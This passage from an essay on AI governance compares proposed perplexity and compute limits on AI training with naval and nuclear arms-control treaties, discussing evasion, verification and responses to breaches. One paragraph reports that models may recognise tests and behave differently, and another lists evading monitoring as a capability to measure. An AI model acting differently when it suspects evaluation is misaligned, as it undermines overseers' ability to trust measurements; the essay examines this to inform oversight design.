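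Kaplan would keep loss and add three other measures: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to define. For overall capability, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many tests into a single scale without assuming how ability grows with time or compute. Such a scale ranks models well enough, but its scores have no natural unit, and somebody would still have to decide which score is dangerous.

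The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed other measurements alongside perplexity, and according to Larsen and colleagues he acknowledged that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare between companies, isn't tied to practical tests of danger and has no known minimum. They still support his proposal because they think its gaps make it incomplete rather than harmful, and an imperfect standard could be amended.

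Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much such a cap might slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer exactly, because the companies behind these models were free to improve their pretraining, and under a cap they would have put more money and talent into other parts of development.

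### Exclusions become design room

The treaties support an argument with three premises:

1. A party values capability whatever its source.
2. The rule limits some sources and leaves others free.
3. Shifting effort to the free sources costs less than the added capability is worth.

When all three premises hold, the party builds what the treaty does not limit. Navies did this with cruisers after 1922, and the superpowers did it with MIRVs after 1972. The third premise can fail, as it did for Japan's 600-ton torpedo boats. They were unstable, and Japan removed much of their armament after the Tomozuru capsized.

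For a limit on perplexity, the first two premises clearly hold, since customers pay for what a finished model does. The third held in the past, when OpenAI gained 22 points on Anthropic's index between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. It might fail later if reinforcement learning needs ever better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues consider this unsettled, but think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Staying under the chip limit plainly took little change, since Nvidia only had to slow the links on its A100 and H100.

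Drafters can respond by covering more sources, as Kaplan suggests. But Lowenthal's finding about units of account also applies, because each new quantity needs its own monitoring. An inspector can calculate a model's loss from a file of text, but estimating how much AI speeds up research depends on the company's internal records and someone's judgement.

### Self-reported figures need an independent measurement

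A declared figure is weak evidence if the party reporting it gains from a low number, can make it agree with everything outsiders see, and controls access to what is being measured. Germany's declaration of Bismarck at 35,000 tons met all three conditions. A declaration can still be accurate, as the Soviet count of new submarine tubes was in 1975, when the American estimate was wrong. But the United States could establish this only by checking its own evidence.

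A developer under a perplexity limit would be in Germany's position. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their heights. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.125. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

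Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare one test text for every company. To rule out a deliberately handicapped model, the third party would also need access to each model before reinforcement learning, and to the training code and data. Like putting Gorizia in a dry dock, this would expose much more than the number in question. Daley warns that monitoring training could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. He wants channels that pass on only the evidence of compliance and let the inspected party verify what information was sent, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

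Unlike a ship being weighed, a model may recognise that it is being tested and react, a problem that the UK AI Security Institute described in December 2026. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, it could make a trigger based on capability scores or on its ability to evade monitoring unreliable. Perplexity is probably less vulnerable, because the examiner calculates it from the probabilities that a raw model assigns to a given text and does not need the model to cooperate in a task.

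### Detection does not by itself produce a response

A government that discovers a breach still has to decide whether to act. If acting has serious drawbacks, the evidence leaves room for doubt and no rule requires a response, it may reasonably do nothing. Britain made no formal complaint about Gorizia. But in 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their battleship limit without proof that Japan had exceeded it.

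A training trigger is meant to remove discretion over the response by fixing it in advance. But someone must still decide whether the trigger has been met, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki names no adjudicator. The naval powers answered Japan by allowing themselves larger ships, whereas a party to a training trigger would have to stop its own work, losing income and perhaps its lead, so it would have a strong motive to dispute the measurement.

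Daley gives a precedent for such disputes. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty the government would tolerate, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspection. Daley expects the same fight over how large a hidden AI training run the monitors must be able to find, with what probability and how soon. Opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

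Fast detection and response matter more for training runs than they did for ships. A navy needed years to build an illegal battleship and had only one when it finished, but a developer can copy a model as soon as it is trained. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after it ends, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". He proposes that the chips report on the run while it is under way and that there be a fast procedure for challenges. Agreed penalties would start with closer inspection and could extend to suspending access to markets.

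An agreement could also treat a refusal to be measured as sufficient grounds to act, as was done in 1938. Companies have innocent reasons to keep their methods secret, as Japan had for its naval plans, so a refusal would prove little about the model. Acting on a refusal would be fair only if the parties had agreed to the measurement beforehand.

### A crude count can serve if both sides know its error

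Each side can correct a treaty's total for itself if the counting error is known and stable. The Soviet Union could accept START I's discount for American bombers because it knew the size and direction of the error, and the aircraft would not be able to carry more the following year. Both governments also knew that SALT II overcounted the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

The error in a compute limit is poorly known and changes over time. Suppose the parties to the 2025 draft wanted to lower their maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP so that it always allowed the same capability. With the eight-month halving time, the maximum would have to be 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. But the plausible range for the halving time, from 5 to 14 months, gives maximums from 3.6 × 10²² to 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, more than an eightfold spread. The restrictions on research might slow the drift, though nobody could say by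 how much.

Software also changes faster than fleets. The naval powers took eight years to bring small aircraft carriers into their count, and Japan had only begun to build one by then. If the compute needed for a given AI result halves every eight months, it would fall to about a four-thousandth over the same period. Scher and colleagues allow the coalition to revise the thresholds once the agreement is in effect, and short, fixed intervals between revisions would suit AI better than rare conferences. Parties could then adjust the thresholds to new evidence, but they would have to negotiate almost continuously.

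### Whether AI has an equivalent of tonnage

Some critics think no such limit could work. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the Washington think tank R Street, says there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It argues that a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its capability, and that outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme from one in breach. It supports talks with China and crisis channels but opposes binding limits, because they would hold back whichever side honoured them.

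R Street is right about parameters, and its point about research is a serious problem for any ban on better algorithms. But its comparison makes tonnage look like a better measure than it was. The Washington definition left out fuel, and two cruisers of 10,000 tons could differ greatly in speed and armour. The advantage of tonnage was that it applied to a large physical object and was calculated by an agreed method. Training compute shares that advantage, at least for the biggest runs.

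The R Street commentary's history is also one-sided. It claims that Japan left the naval treaties in 1934, built without restriction and gained an advantage over navies organised around the limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 but remained bound until the end of 1936, and by mid-1938 the other powers had raised their own limit. The battleships Yamato and Musashi then did little in the war's decisive years. The commentary's other example is stronger. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, which the states that complied did not anticipate.

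Daley places AI between these cases. A fermenter looks much the same from outside whether it is making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large training cluster is easier to find because it consumes power, needs cooling and depends on a narrow supply chain, although the same cluster may do both commercial and military work. He therefore defends compute as a near-term indicator but denies that it can be a permanent one, because models can gain abilities during inference.

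His proposal also requires less of it than a cap would. In his example, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it, but both could carry on developing AI. He thinks this is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a country that expected its own lead to do so would have no reason to give warning. A threshold for warnings can also be lower than one for a ban, because a country that crosses it has to declare the run rather than give up the model. The lower threshold leaves more room for error in the count, but each additional declared run opens another data centre to monitoring and puts more of its secrets at risk.
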